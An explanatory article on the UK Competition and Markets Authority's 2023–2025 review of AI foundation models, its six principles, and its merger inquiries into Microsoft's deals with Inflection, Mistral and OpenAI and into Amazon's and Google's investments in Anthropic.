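# The UK Competition and Markets Authority on foundation models and AI partnerships, 2024–2025

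## What did the CMA fear from foundation models, and which deals could it review?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition and consumer regulator, reviews mergers and investigates markets that seem to work badly. In May 2023 it opened a review of foundation models, the large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers train on broad data and businesses can adapt to many tasks. Within a year the CMA was warning about a handful of large technology firms. It then opened merger inquiries into their deals with AI developers, and from 2025 it could also use a new digital markets law.

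A foundation model sits in the middle of a supply chain. The short version of the CMA's first report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), lists what a developer needs to build one: compute (specialised chips and data centres, which most developers rent from a cloud provider), data, technical expertise, and capital to pay for the rest. These inputs are "upstream" of the model, and the products that use it are "downstream". A developer can publish a model for download, sell access to it through a programming interface, or build it into its own services. Businesses that download the model or buy access can then put it into search engines, office software and customer service chatbots.

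The CMA reviewed foundation models early because of what had happened in older digital markets. In its launch document, *AI Foundation Models Initial review*, it recalled that a period of "a thousand flowers blooming" can give way to concentrated market power. Its report of 18 September 2023 drew on talks with more than 70 developers, businesses, consumer groups and academics, and described a range of possible futures without predicting which would occur. At one end, many independent developers compete and newcomers can get the inputs they need; at the other, a few firms hold all the leading models and impose unfair prices and terms. Much would depend on whether proprietary data became necessary, whether models had to keep growing, whether large firms and early movers kept an advantage, and whether good open-source models (which others can freely reuse and modify) remained available.

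### The warning of April 2024

Seven months later, on 11 April 2024, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, gave a speech in Washington. The CMA summarised it in these words: "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." *AI Foundation Models* (2024), an update paper the CMA published the same day, explained the reasons for those concerns.

The CMA argued that a few large firms already had power in important digital markets, and that some of them could shape the new market because they also controlled inputs that developers need or the routes by which models reach users. They had an incentive to do so because AI might disrupt their older businesses. In a strategic update later that month, the CMA (2024) gave an illustrative rather than complete account of where five of these firms were active.

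| Part of the chain | Firms active there |
|---|---|
| Compute | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Data | Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Model development | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Partnerships and agreements on models | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Model release | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Search | Google, Microsoft |
| Social media | Meta |
| Mobile ecosystems | Apple, Google |
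| PC operating systems and productivity software | Apple, Google, Microsoft |

Google appears in every row except social media. A firm can be present in a market without having power over it, but the CMA identified three specific risks from this pattern.

One of the CMA's fears was that firms controlling critical inputs would restrict access to them. A cloud provider that also makes models could limit rival developers' access to compute and so keep competing models off the market. The CMA added that a firm might also restrict access to protect its business in a related market. A company challenging an established search engine or office suite may need a capable model to build its product, and if nobody can build or supply one on decent terms, the incumbent is protected from that challenge.

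The evidence for this risk was mixed. The CMA's longer companion report of 16 April, *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), cited press reports of waits of up to a year for Nvidia's H100, the chip that most developers used. Talent was scarce too. OpenAI had reportedly offered Google's researchers packages worth $10 million, and one participant in the review argued that top engineers choose employers by their computing resources, so a shortage of compute also makes it harder to hire. But the CMA also found that no single source of data was a "must-have", that developers were making smaller models that needed less compute, and that Nvidia faced new competition in chips. Some of that competition came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it reduces developers' dependence on Nvidia but does little to reduce their dependence on the large cloud providers. The CMA did not allege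 that any of these firms had yet cut off a rival.

A second risk was in deployment, where powerful firms could use products that people already had to steer them towards particular models. They could do this through pre-installation, technical bundling, or better integration for their own services than for rivals', all familiar from earlier technology cases. The CMA's main example was Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on Microsoft's and OpenAI's models and which Microsoft had put into Office, Windows and the Bing search engine. Google was also using its own model in search. The CMA accepted that such integration can bring innovation and efficiency, but it feared a loop in which exclusive access to a leading model strengthens a firm's position in a market that generates rich data, and the data then helps to build the next model.

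It was hard to tell whether users were already becoming locked in. Most of those the CMA asked had never switched model providers. One said switching costs were no worse than for other software, while others worried about exclusivity clauses and technical difficulties. Only about 15% of UK businesses were using any form of AI in late 2023, so there was little switching to observe.

The remaining risk, which led to the merger cases, concerned partnerships. Independent developers need compute and a route to customers, and the large firms have both. That gives the large firms leverage in negotiations, and the CMA warned that they might use investments to "quash competitive threats", even if it was uncertain whether those threats would materialise. Its example was Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, on which the CMA had been seeking views since December 2023. It also mentioned strategic hiring,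 and the technical report cited Microsoft's recent recruitment of the chief executive and other staff of the developer Inflection AI.

All three risks would be worse in a market with "winner-takes-all" dynamics. If a model improves greatly with more user data, or becomes more valuable as more people use it, one or a few suppliers can gain a lead that even a better product cannot overcome. The CMA said that this might not hold for every kind of AI service, but that some markets where firms were deploying models already had these features. Here too the evidence was mixed. One participant in the review suggested that models might learn from user feedback much as recommendation systems do, while another replied that it could not currently retrain on such feedback and that doing so would be very expensive.

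The update paper also covered harm to consumers, which does not depend on market power. Firms could use AI to make subscription traps, hidden advertising and fake reviews more effective. They could also mislead people by accident, when a model produces false but confident-sounding answers. The CMA was concerned that some businesses had denied responsibility for the information AI tools on their websites gave customers, and cited reports of an airline held liable for its chatbot's bad advice. It was also concerned about personalised pricing, because customers can rarely see it.

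### What the count of partnerships measured

The most quoted figure in the update paper is its "interconnected web" of over 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. This figure measures how densely connected the industry was, not how many developers had lost their independence. The CMA compiled the list from public sources going back to 2019 and included cash investments and any relationship that one of the parties had called a partnership or collaboration. Some deals gave a developer access to supercomputers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and those Amazon and Google each made with Anthropic. Others supplied data (Google and Reddit) or only placed a model in a cloud firm's catalogue (Google and Mistral). Several large firms often backed the same developer, as Microsoft and Nvidia did when they both invested in Inflection.

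The CMA was also fairly generous about the benefits. Partnerships could give developers scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster and more widely, and the CMA allowed that they might be "an essential ingredient for the success of independent developers". It therefore proposed to take each on its facts, and named four features that would make it worry more:

- either party already has power over an input critical to building models;
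- the models involved are highly capable, with significant future potential;
- either party already has power in a market where firms use models or could use them;
- either party gains influence over how the other develops or deploys its models, particularly if the two exchange information and their incentives can align.

A catalogue listing for a minor model would score low on all of these. Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI plainly would not.

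### Six principles, and what firms said about them

The CMA's general answer to the risks was a set of principles for the industry. It had proposed seven in September 2023 and, after consultation, folded "flexibility" into "choice". The final six, as the CMA worded them in its strategic update, come to this:

- Access: developers can get data, compute, expertise and funding without undue restrictions, and early success does not harden into a disproportionate advantage.
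- Diversity: the market sustains a variety of models and business models, both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses and consumers can decide how to use models, combine several services, and switch without being stuck with one provider.
- Fair dealing: firms do not favour their own products, or tie or bundle products, in anti-competitive ways.
- Transparency: users and businesses get the right information about the risks and limits of models.
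- Accountability: developers and deployers answer for what the models produce.

These principles were not binding. The CMA "urged" firms to follow them, but a firm faced no penalty just for ignoring one. Firms were still bound by existing competition and consumer law. In the summary of its first report, the CMA told businesses that they must comply with those laws and offered the principles as additional guidance.

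That may help explain the friendly reception. The CMA met over 30 interested parties about its proposals, held a workshop for 45 people from civil society and universities, and spoke to about 20 more parties in early 2024. It reported strong support for using principles, and no one asked to change the fair dealing principle. It mostly did not name the respondents, so readers cannot tell which comments came from the large firms and which from their rivals. Respondents disagreed about practice. Some doubted that models built on different architectures could ever be interoperable, and others feared that the biggest companies would write the technical standards. Some thought the existing range of models was healthy, while one thought power was already concentrating among a few companies. Another noted that open-source development depends on large technology companies continuing to allow it.

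Meta, one of the six firms on the partnership map, later published its own response, *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025). In it, Chris Yiu, Meta's public policy director for Northern Europe, wrote of "working together" so that AI would deliver "innovation, growth and prosperity for all". The reply was cordial, but it was a weak test of the principles because Meta was not among the cloud providers whose deals with developers most worried the CMA. Other regulators gave firmer support. In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission and the two US antitrust agencies issued a joint statement that, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024), echoed the findings of the April update.

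### The merger test as it stood in 2024

The CMA needed legal powers to do more than urge companies to act. A market investigation into cloud services was under way and a digital markets bill was before Parliament, but the power available for partnerships was merger control, which the CMA said it was "stepping up".

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA first decides whether a deal is a "relevant merger situation" and so within its jurisdiction. It considers whether the deal will lead to a substantial lessening of competition in the UK only if it has jurisdiction. This order matters for AI because when the CMA finds that it has no jurisdiction, it stops, and the partnership goes ahead without anyone having decided whether it is harmful.

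For a relevant merger situation to exist, two enterprises must cease to be distinct. An enterprise is the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so the target need not be a whole company. Two enterprises cease to be distinct when they come under common ownership or control, and control has three levels:

1. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to influence a company's commercial policy materially without determining it. Under the CMA's guidance a shareholding above 25% will normally suffice, and a smaller one may do so when board seats or commercial agreements add to it.
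2. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice, without a legal controlling interest.
3. Legal control is a controlling interest, which normally means more than half of the voting rights.

Moving up a level of control can count as a new merger situation, even between firms with long-standing ties. The CMA found that most of the 90-odd partnerships appeared not to involve a stake of 50% or more. That rules out only the most obvious form of control, so these partnerships could still meet the low threshold for the lowest level.

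The deal must then meet one of two size tests. The turnover test requires the target to have UK turnover above £70 million, a high bar for a young AI developer with most of its customers abroad. Under the share of supply test, the parties must together supply or acquire at least 25% of some description of goods or services in the UK, and the deal must increase that share. The CMA has wide discretion over the description, which need not match an economic market, but the parties must overlap in something. A cloud provider that made no models could invest in a model developer without increasing anyone's share. The five firms in the table all made models, so an overlap was at least possible.

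Finally, the CMA can review a deal before completion, but it can refer a completed one for in-depth investigation only within four months of completion, or of the material facts becoming public if that is later. This time limit alone probably ruled out reviewing many of the partnerships on a map going back to 2019, unless their terms had since changed enough to raise the level of control.

If the deal qualifies, the CMA examines it in up to two phases. Phase 1 lasts up to 40 working days and has a low threshold. The deal goes to phase 2 if there is a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition, unless the firms offer remedies that the CMA accepts. In phase 2, a group drawn from an independent panel has up to 24 weeks, which can be extended, to decide on the balance of probabilities whether there is a relevant merger situation and whether it harms competition. The CMA can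 block a deal or order the firms to undo it only after phase 2.

Firms had no general duty to notify the CMA of a merger, so the regulator had to find the relevant deals itself and work out from contracts whether they conferred control. In its update paper, the CMA acknowledged that not all partnerships would fall within the merger rules and that "some may have been structured to seek to avoid them", though it named none. It conceded that some arrangements outside the rules might still be harmful, and said it would use its reviews partly to find out which arrangements the rules covered. Over the following months it considered that question for Microsoft's hiring from Inflection, investments in Mistral and Anthropic, and the OpenAI partnership.

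## When does a mass hiring or a minority investment count as a merger?

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the AI developer Inflection, along with almost all of their colleagues. Microsoft did not buy the company. Inflection kept its models and its consumer chatbot, Pi, and under new management turned towards selling AI to businesses. The CMA decided on 4 September that this was a merger all the same, and then cleared it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists four agreements that accompanied the job offers:

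- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, for which Microsoft paid a fee;
- a waiver, also paid for, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring the staff;
- a larger line of credit from Microsoft to Inflection, with fewer limits on how Inflection could spend it;
- a transition agreement, under which some of the engineers Microsoft had just hired would go on giving Inflection technical support.

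The CMA withheld the sums. Microsoft also obtained compute clusters. The CMA treated these as part of the overall deal, but its conclusion did not depend on them.

### When a team is an enterprise

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", a phrase from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about the ferry company SeaFrance. Firms ordinarily grow by buying equipment or hiring people separately in the market, and merger control does not cover this. It applies when a firm gets more than it could have got that way, and the extra benefit arises because the assets had already worked together in someone else's business.

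Several facts supported Microsoft's position. Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that the new hires could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned Pi and was free to decide what to do with it. In late August, Inflection announced that it would cap free use of Pi while it built up its business offering, and Microsoft cited this as further evidence that Inflection controlled Pi's future.

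The CMA replied that the team was the core of the business. Models and chatbots go out of date quickly, so the intellectual property soon loses its value unless skilled people keep developing the product. Microsoft could have hired as many engineers from different firms, but they would not have had the established projects, shared know-how and ways of working that let Inflection's team start straight away on Copilot, Microsoft's own chatbot. Inflection's work on consumer AI had therefore continued inside Microsoft. The CMA considered that the staff and their know-how were enough on their own to make up an enterprise, and that the licence further supported this conclusion.

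The waiver is probably the best evidence for the CMA's view. Microsoft had to secure it before making the job offers, and a company that is only hiring staff does not usually compensate their old employer's shareholders. The evidence that the work continued is harder for outsiders to judge, because the CMA redacted nearly everything it quoted from Microsoft's board papers and from Suleyman's speech to his staff.

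The CMA's guidance already allowed that a transfer of employees could be enough if their know-how let a business activity continue. Under this principle, hiring a few researchers from a rival would not count as a merger, because the rival's remaining team would carry on its work. It is uncertain how the principle applies between those extremes, and Microsoft had little reason to test the finding in court because the CMA cleared the deal.

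### How ChatGPT met the 25% test

Inflection's UK turnover was too small for the turnover test, so the CMA needed the share of supply test. It measured shares by UK visits to the websites of 14 chatbots in February 2024, the month before the deal, using estimates from the web traffic firm SimilarWeb. It published the results as ranges.

| Chatbot | Share of UK web visits, February 2024 |
|---|---|
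| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| These three combined | 60–70% |
| Google's Gemini (formerly Bard) | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% |
| Nine others | 0–5% each |

Copilot and Pi together had at most 10%. The deal passed the 25% test on this measure only because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its first investment in 2019. The CMA added in a footnote that it had not reached a view on whether the OpenAI partnership itself fell within the merger rules. These positions are compatible because Microsoft could have had influence for years without any recent change that the CMA could review. The CMA later concluded in its OpenAI decision, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes, that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019.

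Microsoft challenged the data. SimilarWeb did not count visits through mobile apps or the use of chatbots inside other software, and Microsoft itself had picked the 14 chatbots on a best-efforts basis. Neither flaw looks large enough to change the result. For the combined share to fall below 25%, the chatbots missing from the list would have needed 1.4 to 1.8 times as many visits as all 14 put together, or more than twice ChatGPT's total.

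Microsoft's stronger objection was that its share of visits had not risen at all, because Pi's users had stayed with Inflection and Microsoft had no plan to move them. The CMA answered that Pi's visits just before the deal were the best available measure of the strength of the team that had moved, and that this team now supplied chatbots by developing Copilot. That reasoning holds if the team is the enterprise, but it means the CMA relied on the customers of a product Microsoft did not acquire to meet a test about supply. Pi's small share was enough because the law sets no minimum for the increase.

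### Why the CMA cleared the Inflection deal

The CMA found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in either consumer chatbots or foundation models. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots, well behind the ninth. Its visits barely grew between January and April 2024, while those of many rivals grew materially.

Inflection's models did reasonably well on standard tests, and the company promoted its chatbot, Pi, for its emotional intelligence, meaning a warm, responsive style of conversation. Most competitors knew too little about Inflection to judge this quality, and there was no objective way to measure it. Several said that other chatbots had similar qualities, and the CMA concluded that rivals could readily copy Pi's features if consumers came to value them. Microsoft regularly tracked other competitors in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection.

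Inflection had only begun to offer its models to businesses. One potential customer told the CMA that rivals could provide comparable qualities, and another could not identify anything that made Inflection stand out.

The CMA could have found harm without showing that Inflection's plans would have succeeded, so its decision not to do so reflected more than uncertainty about the future. On the evidence, Inflection was a weak competitor with a talented team. Two competitors said that the engineers and their leaders were among Inflection's key advantages, and one of them also mentioned its independence from the large technology firms. But both of the CMA's theories of harm concerned the loss of Inflection as a rival. The CMA did not separately assess whether adding this team would strengthen Microsoft in cloud services or office software, though its update paper that April had raised strategic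 hiring as a concern.

### How a contract can give influence

In the other cases, no team changed employer, and the CMA had to decide whether a minority investment, combined with commercial contracts, gave the investor material influence over a developer that stayed formally independent. It first set out its approach in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a decision of 17 May on a French developer then about a year old.

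Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. It had no seat on the board and no veto, so its shareholding could not plausibly give it influence. The CMA therefore looked at the contracts, and said that each kind could give influence in the right conditions:

- A compute agreement could do so if it made the developer dependent on the supplier, for example by requiring exclusivity or by restricting how the developer commercialised its intellectual property. Mistral's commitment to Microsoft covered only a modest part of its contracted compute.
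- A distribution agreement could create the same dependence if the developer relied on one cloud platform to reach customers. Mistral's models were also on Amazon's platform, Snowflake's and its own.
- Joint research could contribute too. Microsoft and Mistral had agreed only that they might collaborate in future, which the CMA thought unlikely to give Microsoft influence.

None of the contracts required Mistral to get Microsoft's consent before taking a decision. The CMA found no material influence and therefore no jurisdiction.

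The outcome was expected, but the reasoning worried some in the industry. In *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, Hirst (2024) called the grounds for suspicion "threadbare at best". He compared the case with Amazon's 16% stake in the delivery company Deliveroo, where the CMA had found enough influence to investigate, but Amazon also had a board seat and supplied cloud computing. He was more troubled by the idea of dependency, because it could apply to many ordinary supply relationships, such as Netflix's use of Amazon's cloud or Apple's purchases of chips from Qualcomm. If the CMA could investigate only a few of these, it would treat similar companies differently.

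Under the CMA's test, a developer's dependence on a supplier counted only if it let the supplier materially influence the developer's commercial policy. The CMA gave no figure for how much compute from one supplier would be too much, and a company could not easily tell in advance.

### Two investors in Anthropic

Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on fairly similar terms. The CMA found that it could not review either partnership, but gave different reasons in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

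| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| Investment | $4 billion in notes convertible into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares, and notes convertible into more of them |
| Compute | Primary cloud provider, including Amazon's own AI chips | A further major supplier, including Google's own AI chips |
| Distribution of Claude | Amazon Bedrock, non-exclusive | Google's Vertex AI, non-exclusive |
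| Right to consult and advise Anthropic's management | Yes | Yes |
| Material influence | Left undecided | Not found |
| Turnover test | Not met | Not met |
| Share of supply test | Not met | Left undecided |

In the Amazon case, the CMA began with the size tests. It tried various descriptions of goods and services, and various ways of measuring them, but Amazon and Anthropic's combined share never reached 25%. It did not publish the descriptions. Amazon had its own family of models, Titan, but no product with traffic close to ChatGPT's. Because neither size test was met, the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, though it said the supply agreements and consultation rights could in principle contribute to such a finding.

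Google's investment in Anthropic was more likely to meet the share of supply test, because Gemini and Claude were two of the world's leading models, but the CMA examined Google's influence over Anthropic instead. It withheld the size of Google's stake. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics, citing court documents, later reported that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, had invested more than $3 billion, and could not own more than 15%. Google had no votes, no board seats and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

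The remaining possible source of influence was a side letter, first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024, that gave Google rights to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, through its Amazon inquiry. It accepted that such rights could be a means of influence, but other investors held the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. The CMA also considered whether Google's standing in AI might give its advice unusual weight, and noted that Amazon and other shareholders also had expertise.

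The CMA reasoned similarly about supply. Anthropic bought compute from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors, apparently to avoid depending on any one of them. None of the agreements required Google's consent to Anthropic's decisions. The internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in setting its commercial policy. These documents are better evidence than the contract terms alone, because a supplier can have influence that no contract mentions.

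The CMA treated Amazon as a counterweight to Google, both as a rival investor with expertise and as Anthropic's primary cloud provider. This is slightly odd, because the CMA had never decided whether Amazon itself had material influence over Anthropic. Much of what it said about Google would also apply to Amazon, which held non-voting securities and non-exclusive contracts. But Amazon supplied more of Anthropic's compute, which was the more obvious source of dependence under the Mistral approach, so the case for material influence was stronger for Amazon than for Google.

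### Was turnover the wrong measure?

One objection to the Amazon decision is that turnover is a poor measure of a young AI company's importance, and Anthropic's later growth supports this. The Futurum Group's analyst note *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at only $87 million in January 2024, or about £69 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in the Google decision. Anthropic would have fallen just short of the £70 million threshold even if all its customers had been British.

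Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $1 billion by December 2024 and $9 billion by the end of 2025. By then, about 1% of that revenue coming from UK customers would have been enough for Anthropic to pass the turnover test. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. When the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it raised $81 billion and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

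The share of supply test is meant to cover deals however small the target's revenue. In 2024 it covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which had a minor chatbot, but not Amazon's investment in Anthropic. This was mostly because Microsoft already had more than 25% of chatbot visits once the CMA counted ChatGPT, so any overlap with Inflection was enough to meet the test. Amazon had no such share.

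Anthropic's growth shows that turnover was a poor guide to its importance, but not that the CMA missed a harmful merger. Amazon and Google still had no ordinary votes when the company went public. They were expected to hold stakes of 14.7% and 13.7% after the listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives 50.1% of the votes to a company owned by Anthropic's founders. An independent trust chooses a majority of the board.

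The compute arrangements raise more concern. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion more in Anthropic, with another $30 billion to follow if Anthropic met performance targets, and to support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an Amazon credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers capacity. But Anthropic was in a far better position to refuse a supplier's demands than it had been in 2024, because it had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The CMA's finding on Google covered the partnership only "in its current form", which did not include these later terms.

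There is also a good case for fixed thresholds, even if they miss a company like Anthropic. Firms can check a turnover figure before they sign a deal, whereas nobody could have known in 2024 which developers would become important. Inflection also had well-known founders and capable models, but its chatbot did not succeed. A regulator that claimed jurisdiction over any promising developer would review many companies like Inflection. Hirst reported that developers feared losing investors and cloud partners, and pointed out that thresholds protect small companies from heavy regulatory burdens. Mistral, with a few dozen employees, had to answer a questionnaire and make a legal submission before the CMA announced its interest.

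It is unclear how much investment such inquiries deter. Amazon and Google kept investing in Anthropic, but they did so after the CMA had closed its cases. Hirst's evidence consists mostly of fears that developers and critics expressed.

A fixed threshold could use the price of the deal instead of turnover. It would also be easy to check in advance, and could have separated Amazon's $4 billion investment from Microsoft's €15 million one without any forecast of which developer would succeed. However, price does not measure how much business a company does in the UK. Parliament changed the thresholds from 2025 but kept turnover and share of supply as the measures.

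## Why did the CMA find that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI?

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was the CMA's main example of a worrying deal in April 2024, and the regulator took longer over it than over any of the others. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, but concluded that it could not review the partnership, partly because Microsoft had first gained influence so long ago. The dates below come from the CMA's decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), and its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

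| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and the partnership begins |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests again (the CMA withheld the sum) |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion under new contracts that run to 2030 |
| 17–21 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI then reinstates him |
| 8 December 2023 | The CMA invites comments on the partnership |
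| October 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, mostly from other investors |
| 21 January 2025 | Microsoft announces that it has given up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute |
| 4 March 2025 | The CMA formally launches its merger inquiry |
| 5 March 2025 | The CMA decides that it has no jurisdiction |

The formal inquiry lasted a day. The CMA had already done the work in the preliminary stage, which began with the call for comments, so the phase 1 time limit did not constrain it.

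### Why only a rise in control would do

Microsoft told the CMA in May 2024 that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, and the CMA agreed. The four-month limit for referring a deal on that basis had long passed, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, the ability to determine OpenAI's commercial policy.

The CMA had considered the partnership twice before and decided not to investigate. In 2019, AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. A review would probably have failed anyway, since a company with no UK sales could hardly have met either size test. On 1 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new contracts. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI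 since 2019 and the contracts had not changed that.

Admitting to influence did Microsoft little harm, because it placed the reviewable event outside the time limit. OpenAI's position was riskier. It told the CMA in December 2023, and again in May 2024, that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. If that had been right, any influence Microsoft gained in November 2023 would have been new, and the CMA might have been able to review it.

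OpenAI later changed its account. In September 2024 it described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs, and gave examples of their use. The CMA redacted the inputs and most of the examples. By then OpenAI had its own reasons to stress Microsoft's power. It was planning a corporate restructuring, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. But the CMA did not have to rely only on what the companies told it, because it had also obtained internal documents from both.

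### What Microsoft did in November 2023

The CMA opened the case because of events at OpenAI between 17 and 21 November 2023. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman on the 17th. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new research lab. On the 20th a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft confirmed the next morning that it would hire any of them, and that evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would be replaced.

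The CMA concluded that in Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement as OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events", although from the outside it looked like a large investor choosing a company's chief executive. The dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft, which got less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. Afterwards Microsoft spoke mainly to Altman and other executives and had very little direct contact with the board. It was consulted on the new board only through Altman, and the CMA found that Microsoft's role in choosing the members was not decisive.

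The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but said Microsoft had not acted alone, since staff and executives had organised the petition. The staff's pressure was not fully separate from Microsoft's, however, because they were threatening to move there, and its job offers made that threat much more credible. The better argument for the CMA's conclusion is that Microsoft's power in those days came from a crisis it had not started. Microsoft helped decide who ran OpenAI once, when the staff were already in revolt, which is weak evidence that it could set OpenAI's commercial policy in ordinary times.

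### Money, compute and intellectual property

The CMA examined three sources of influence that Microsoft might have over OpenAI in ordinary times, beginning with its investment. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion and was OpenAI's largest investor, but its voting rights gave it little beyond the usual protections for a financial investor. It had no seat on any of OpenAI's boards. The 2019 and 2021 contracts had given it the right to appoint a director of the non-profit, but it never used that right, and the 2023 contracts dropped it. After the November 2023 crisis, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting board observer, which it gave up in July 2024.

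Internal documents showed that Microsoft had more influence than these formal rights suggest. It was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior management, and the CMA saw cases in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. However, the non-profit's board grew from four members to ten by January 2025, most of them independent, and OpenAI raised money from other sources. The investment firm Thrive Capital alone invested more than $1 billion in October 2024, and a group of banks provided a credit facility. OpenAI had therefore become less dependent on Microsoft's money, although Microsoft also invested in the October round.

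Supplying compute gave Microsoft more leverage over OpenAI. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years, while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that this arrangement let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. The arrangement had also affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

The terms announced in January 2025 loosened this hold. Microsoft now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States.

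Microsoft kept its exclusivity over OpenAI's API, the programming interface through which other businesses use the models, so the change did not help rival cloud providers that wanted to serve those customers. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Even with the new terms, the CMA thought that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

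The remaining source was intellectual property. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most work as well as people can. OpenAI kept the right to use the technology itself, and the two companies shared revenue from it. Both could sell products based on it under restrictions, which included needing consent in some cases.

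The CMA's examples of how this worked in practice point in different directions:

- In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's API.
- In the same period Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make that deal.
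- In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which, as Microsoft itself pointed out, targeted Microsoft's existing business customers.
- In late 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something that the CMA redacted entirely.

The published text does not establish that Microsoft stopped the deal in the first example, although it looks like a veto. The Apple example is also ambiguous, because acting with Microsoft's permission does not show that OpenAI was independent. ChatGPT Enterprise is much better evidence against control, because Microsoft would be unlikely to let OpenAI pursue Microsoft's own customers if it determined OpenAI's policy.

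The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own, but could not determine those plans. OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests on compute, new investors and some commercial deals. The CMA therefore concluded that Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control, so there was no relevant merger situation.

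The CMA did not reach a conclusion on any of its concerns about harm to competition. These were that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, both in cloud services and in markets such as office software, and that the partnership might weaken competition in compute, where OpenAI was an important customer. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reported that Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, wrote on LinkedIn that nobody should read the decision as "a clean bill of health".

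### Did the parties change the answer by changing their terms?

The CMA said it had reached its view "particularly in light of recent developments" that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. Microsoft had made the same argument in a submission on 13 January 2025, eight days before it announced the new terms with OpenAI. An obvious objection is that the two companies rewrote the contract that looked worst for them while they were under investigation, and the CMA then judged the new version.

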